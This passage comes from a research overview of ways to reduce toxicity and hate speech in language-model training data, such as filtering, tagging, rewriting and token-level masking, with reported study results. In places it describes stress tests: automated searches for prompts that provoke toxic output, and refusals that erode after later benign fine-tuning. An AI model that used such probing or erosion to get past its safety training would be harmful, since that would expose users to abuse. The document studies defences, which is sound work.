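An entanglement value of 0 means that no other concept overlaps with the one being measured, and 1 means that another lies along the same line. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, a rare pattern became less entangled as it appeared more often in training. In OLMo-1B, simple classifiers were tested on how well they could detect toxicity from the model's internal activity. Adding 4chan text to the training data raised their average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it gave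 the model more components from which toxicity could be detected especially well, and steering relies on those components.

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Strong steering raised the loss to 2.88 for the C4 model and 3.23 for the 4chan model. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to that of the strongly steered C4 model. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the C4 model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing because both models had almost the same loss afterwards (2.71 and 2.73). Fine-tuning on good answers made little difference.

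The experiment does not settle whether to filter toxic text, although the team says that it has given a definitive answer. The 4chan models trained on more text in total, and no control model received the same amount of extra text from a polite forum. A corpus that is 10% 4chan posts is also unlike ordinary web text, in which Mendu and colleagues found far less toxic material. However, the DPO scores improved with just 5% 4chan text, to 33.9 and 19.9. All the results rely on Perspective, which the DeepMind team had found less reliable after detoxification.

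In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found that, under ordinary use, a base model trained only on safe text was more likely to comply with harmful requests than three models whose training data also covered harmful material. All four had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 600 billion tokens each. The three models' data also included examples of refusals and harmful web text that a language model had rewritten with explanations of the dangers. This material was introduced at the start of training for one model, after 20% of training for another and after 60% for the third.

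The experiment suggests that deleting harmful text works less well alone than when combined with explanations and examples of refusal. It does not show that deletion is worse than keeping the text, because none of the four models trained on unfiltered text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which introduced these additions, reports that the full set cut a base model's harmful completions from 44% to 11%. Sam and colleagues found little difference in general ability, with average scores between 35.6% and 37.2% on seven benchmarks. Their safety tests covered many kinds of harmful requests, so the results may not hold for hate speech in particular.

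*Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers a reason why deletion may do little lasting good here. It distinguishes knowledge, such as the steps for making a weapon, from tendencies, such as writing in an abusive style. A model that never read the steps cannot easily work them out, but it can pick up a style from a few examples. On this view, a filter for weapons research is more likely to have a lasting effect than one for insults. The paper reports that a model trained on text filtered for toxicity and other harms was only slightly better than an unfiltered one at resisting further training meant to bring harmful behaviour back, and was particularly vulnerable to harmful examples placed in a prompt.

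Even later training on safe images can undo some of a filter's benefit, at least in models that generate images. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that filtering reduced unsafe images without noticeably harming quality, although models trained on no unsafe images still produced some. When the researchers trained every model further on safe, attractive images, the rate of unsafe output rose in every case. They suspect the models had become better at producing realistic images of all kinds, including unsafe ones.

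A team that plans to release a base model for others to build on therefore has better evidence for a moderate toxicity filter than a team that will train its own model further. The second team can test its filter by training small models on three versions of the corpus: unfiltered, filtered, and with the same amount of text deleted at random. All three models should go through the same later training before the team compares them. People, or at least a classifier not used in the filtering, should judge the output. The team should also measure how well each model recognizes hate speech, and calculate loss separately for each group and dialect. Li and colleagues give only one ToxiGen score for prompts about 13 groups, so their results cannot show whether a model that is easier to detoxify on average also treats each group better.

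## Alternatives to deleting flagged text

Instead of deleting flagged text, a builder can mark it for the model, rewrite it, exclude only its worst words from training, or keep it and rely on later training to make the model polite. Most of these methods use the same imperfect scores as a deletion filter, but a wrong score has different consequences. That difference matters because most of the flagged text in an ordinary corpus may be harmless.

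### Tagging

In tagging, also called conditional training, the model trains on all the text, with markers showing which parts a classifier flagged. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored 1.95 million documents sentence by sentence with Detoxify. They put a marker meaning "good" before each sentence with a low enough toxicity score and one meaning "bad" before the others. After training, they prompted the model with the "good" marker and blocked it from generating any markers itself.

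Without a prompt, the 124-million-parameter model trained with markers produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. Deleting the most toxic documents also worked well, but it reduced toxicity less than tagging and, unlike tagging, lowered accuracy on LAMBADA. Tagging worked best when used throughout pretraining. Models trained with markers only in the last half or last tenth of training were more toxic.

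Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to tag the training text and to score the model's output, so the scores don't reveal Detoxify's own mistakes. The tagged model could also still produce abuse. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, the tagged model's toxicity scores kept rising over ten rounds, although they remained far below the ordinary model's.

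The markers may also have drawbacks. In the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak suggests that a model trained with markers predicts ordinary text a little less well because ordinary text contains no markers. Li and colleagues, who added 4chan posts to their training text, avoided markers because they thought artificial strings would distort the language the model learns.

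Tagging a harmless sentence as "bad" instead of deleting it still lets the model learn facts and vocabulary from it. But the model also learns that such sentences don't belong in "good" text. If the classifier flags harmless mentions of gay people, the model will probably avoid mentioning them, much as a model trained on filtered text would.

The builder also has to choose the tags before training. A builder who tags only toxicity and later wants to control polite sexism has to train the model again. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this with 844 tags for all kinds of content, derived from the internal activity of an existing model. Their three-billion-parameter model receives the tags through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. Users can steer the model towards or away from a subject by describing that subject in a sentence. The model resisted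 hostile prompts that defeated other ways of steering similar models. A wrong tag could still steer it in the wrong direction, and a subject not covered by the 844 tags would be hard to control.

### Tags with explanations and refusals

*Safety Pretraining* combines tagging with several kinds of added text. It scores web text for harm from 0 to 5 and uses a language model to rewrite passages that score 1 to 3 so that they explain the dangers. It turns passages that score 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turns those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

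They also inserted copies of a warning marker at random positions in flagged text, equal to 5% of the text's length. When the finished model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the marker after each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, then keeps the most probable continuation from the rest.

The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this material. They then taught each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and finally trained it on school mathematics problems. These problems contain nothing harmful, but training on them can weaken a model's refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this final step.

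| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text that scored 0, plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | about 8% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly worse than using no filter. The five-point gap could be partly chance, but strict deletion clearly did not help. The model trained with rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons averaged 42.9% on nine benchmarks of general ability, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 42.8%. When the markers were added only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that tagging works best from the start. Sam and colleagues similarly found that safety material survived the mathematics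 training better if it was introduced at the beginning of pretraining or after the first 20%.

These requests covered hacking, fraud, physical harm and much else, so the table is weak evidence about hate speech. A model could refuse to write a racist speech and still repeat a stereotype in an answer on another topic.

The scores were often too high. One language model the researchers tested as a scorer gave 4 out of 5 to an article about homemade robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. The researchers rejected that model, but the two classifiers they chose also flagged many harmless texts, partly because the researchers used the higher of the two scores. A deletion filter with such a strict rule would lose a lot of harmless text. Here, harmless passages that scored 1 to 3 were rewritten instead of deleted, so the mistakes did less damage.

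### Rewriting flagged passages

Rewriting is meant to remove the abuse from a passage and keep the information. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's political board. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, close to the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini had invented. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals and much more varied than the invented conversations.

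To check whether facts had survived the rewriting, the team had Gemini turn facts from the messages into questions. A smaller model trained on the rewritten messages answered 92% of the questions correctly. The test is lenient because Gemini both rewrote the messages and chose the facts, so a fact it left out of the rewritten messages was probably missing from the questions too.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Detoxification for LLM* that simply telling a model to rewrite toxic text may not be enough. They told a model to rewrite a collection of hate speech, then trained GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the result. Before this training, GPT-2 XL wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 54% of openings. Afterwards, it did so for 48%.

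Their full method reduced it to 18%. They trained a small model on the hate speech. During rewriting, they lowered the probability of words that the small model rated as more likely than the rewriting model did. They then produced several versions of each passage and chose one by its Detoxify score and its similarity in meaning to the original.

The trained model's writing became much more repetitive, with the measured variety of word pairs falling from 0.43 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues also warn that rewriting can lose tone, emotion and sarcasm. They used Detoxify both to help choose the passages and to score the model, which probably makes the result look better than it is. They further trained existing models on rewritten hate speech, so they did not test what happens when rewritten passages make up a small part of a pretraining corpus. The BabyLM experiment did test this, and rewriting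 reduced bias only a little.

If a classifier wrongly flags a quotation, rewriting it can do more damage than deleting it. When a court report quotes a man who called his neighbours vermin, deletion leaves a gap in the report, but a polite rewrite attributes words to him that he never said. Rewriting can also remove detail. One page in *Safety Pretraining* described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about a picture, and the parent's explanation of racism names neither the city nor the year. Builders who rewrite news or history should exclude quotations from rewriting and have people compare a sample of the new passages with the originals.

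The computation needed for rewriting is another obstacle. Training takes about three times as much computation per word as generating text with a model of the same size, so Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a whole corpus could take up to a third as much computation as training on it. Rewriting only a flagged 5% would take less than 2% as much as the training run. The builder can save more computation by rewriting with a smaller model and reusing the rewritten text for later models.

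### Removing words instead of documents

A filter can act on single tokens and leave the rest of the document alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests this with medical knowledge, which the researchers tried to remove without harming knowledge of biology. They trained a classifier to flag medical tokens, then compared masking those tokens with removing them. With masking, the model reads a flagged token as context but does not learn to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

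For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than deleting documents. The advantage was large in the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, a model of this size predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth after document deletion.

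When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but the model then needed more training to recover the harmless knowledge it had lost.

Applying these results to hate speech is an inference, and it may not hold. After token removal, the models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model did. The researchers think this was easy because the models were unfamiliar with medical words. Hate speech mostly uses familiar words. A model that has never read "I can't stand people from that country" as part of an attack has still read every word in it, and a classifier would have trouble deciding which of those words to remove.

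In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested a token-level method on toxicity. They scored each token by estimating how much learning from it would raise the probability of toxic output, rather than by whether it looked toxic, using about 10,000 toxic examples for reference. They then subtracted the token's effect on harmless output, because common words and punctuation otherwise scored high.

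They first tried deleting the documents with the most influence on toxic output. Deleting up to 10% of them reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 13%. They then kept the documents and trained the model against the worst tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 2% of the text:

loss = −(sum of ln p over other tokens) + λ × (sum of ln p over flagged tokens)

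As before, p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (Coalson and colleagues used 1). Training lowers the loss, so it raises p for ordinary tokens and lowers it for flagged ones. The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than untreated ones. However, they had at most 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on only a billion tokens. Coalson and colleagues also used Detoxify both to select the toxic examples and to score the output.

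With masking, a wrong flag does very little harm, because the model can still read the word and only misses one chance to learn it. Removal also takes away context, which makes the surrounding words harder to understand. The penalty is the riskiest choice, because if the method wrongly flags a reclaimed slur or a group's name, the model learns to avoid that word, which is worse than never having seen the sentence.

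Computing the influence scores also takes a lot of processor time. Scoring a billion tokens with a small model took 7.5 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 7,500 processor hours, although the builder could reuse the scores for other models.

### Scoring with a language model's own predictions

All the methods so far need a way to find harmful text, and a classifier trained on comments is only one possibility. The filter in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, from the company Cohere, instead uses the likelihood that a language model gives to a prewritten hateful or political statement:

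score = ln P(statement given the opening of the document)

A sentence openly stating that one race is inferior to another is likely to follow a document that argues for this view and very unlikely to follow a recipe. The method uses this difference in likelihood to flag documents. It needs no labelled comments, and a builder can adapt it to a new kind of propaganda by writing a new sentence. The documents it flagged were mostly different from those Perspective flagged.

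The trained model became less toxic and lost little accuracy, as the earlier comparison with a block list showed. But the filter was imprecise. Eleven employees read a sample of documents and judged that, of those the filter proposed to remove, 9.4% were harmful, 5.9% discussed or opposed harmful views, and 83.2% were harmless. Harmful documents were still about 14 times as common among those proposed for removal as among the rest.

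One statement, "Antifa is anti-American", led the filter to remove a conservative group's description of itself and a newspaper's rules asking commenters to avoid hateful material. This method can therefore still wrongly remove news and other formal text. The scoring model was trained on plenty of news, so the style is familiar, but a political statement is also a likely continuation of a neutral article about politics.

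The method found harmful text less well with statements about sexism and homophobia than with political ones. It also used only the start of each document, and smaller scoring models, with 128 and 355 million parameters, did not work reliably. The Cohere team deleted the text it found, so a wrong score did as much harm as in any other deletion filter. A builder could instead use the scores to choose which documents a larger language model or a person reads, and low precision would then do less harm.

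### Restoring a group's share after filtering

Developers who do delete flagged text can try to rebalance the remaining data. In 2022, OpenAI described doing this with images for DALL-E 2, its image generator. Filtering out sexual and violent images had reduced the share of women in the training data, so OpenAI gave extra weight to the remaining images that resembled those the filter had removed most often.

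For text, the simplest version gives each group's documents the weight

weight = group's share before filtering ÷ group's share after filtering

In the hypothetical dialect example, deleting whole documents reduced the dialect's share of acceptable text from 5% to 2.2%. Weighting the remaining documents could restore the 5% share. Each dialect document would get a weight of about 2.3, and every other document a weight of 0.97. The model would then learn from each dialect document as if it appeared about 2.3 times.

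The extra weight restores the group's share of the training text but not the text that was deleted. If the filter deleted people's accounts of being abused, the model trains on more of those people's other writing. Hateful text that the filter missed also counts 2.3 times if it mentions the group or imitates its dialect. The builder has to know which documents belong to the group, and programs that identify African American English on web pages are so unreliable that most of the extra weight could go to lists of search terms.

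Another alternative is to weight text by its toxicity score, so that polite sentences influence the model more than rude ones. Korbak and colleagues tried two versions of this. Both reduced toxicity only slightly and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Keeping the text and relying on later training

In its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta made the best-known case for keeping toxic text in training data. It argued that a model trained on such text is more useful for detecting hate speech, that aggressive filtering can erase some groups from the corpus, and that the model needs fewer examples later to learn safe behaviour. Later experiments support much of this. Models trained on filtered text recognise toxic text less well, filters remove some groups' text more often than others', and the models Li and colleagues trained with some 4chan text were easier to detoxify.

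Relying on later safety training instead of a filter means no acceptable text is deleted because of a wrong score, but the safety training can wear off. In *Safety Pretraining*, every model refused nearly all harmful requests straight after its safety training, including the one trained on unfiltered text. After further training on mathematics problems, that model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the safety training after every change, but it cannot do this for changes others make to a model it has published.

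Few developers now rely on later training alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, for Llama 3. Sam and colleagues describe the usual filters as simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from certain web addresses or pages with explicit profanity.

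*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a recent example of combining filtering with later safety training. Beam's developers removed sexual and other unsuitable content, along with sensitive personal data, before pretraining. They then trained one copy of the model for general ability and another for safety, and used both to teach the final model. They plan to add separate detectors for particular harms.

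### Which method suits which corpus

The best choice depends on how the text will be used. Benchmarks are not meant for training, so tagging and masking have no use there, and people can read every item, as KLUE's annotators did. For a pretraining corpus, the choice also depends on genre, since news from vetted outlets can usually stay unfiltered. In a corpus for training hate speech detectors, the text that other builders want to remove is the most valuable part.

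| Goal | Start with | Also worth testing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small benchmark | Human review of every item, with scores only as a guide | Replacing removed items with new ones about the same groups | Rewriting an item can change its correct answer |
| A pretraining corpus | Deleting the sentences most likely to be harmful, with a threshold tested on each genre | Tagging the remaining doubtful sentences, or rewriting those that are not quotations, first in small models | The classifier's bias can carry over into the tags and the rewritten text |
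| A corpus for training hate speech detectors | Keeping all the text, and using scores from several tools to choose what people label | Adding harmless text that mentions groups, quotes hate or reports violence | A detector that learns from scores instead of human labels copies their mistakes |
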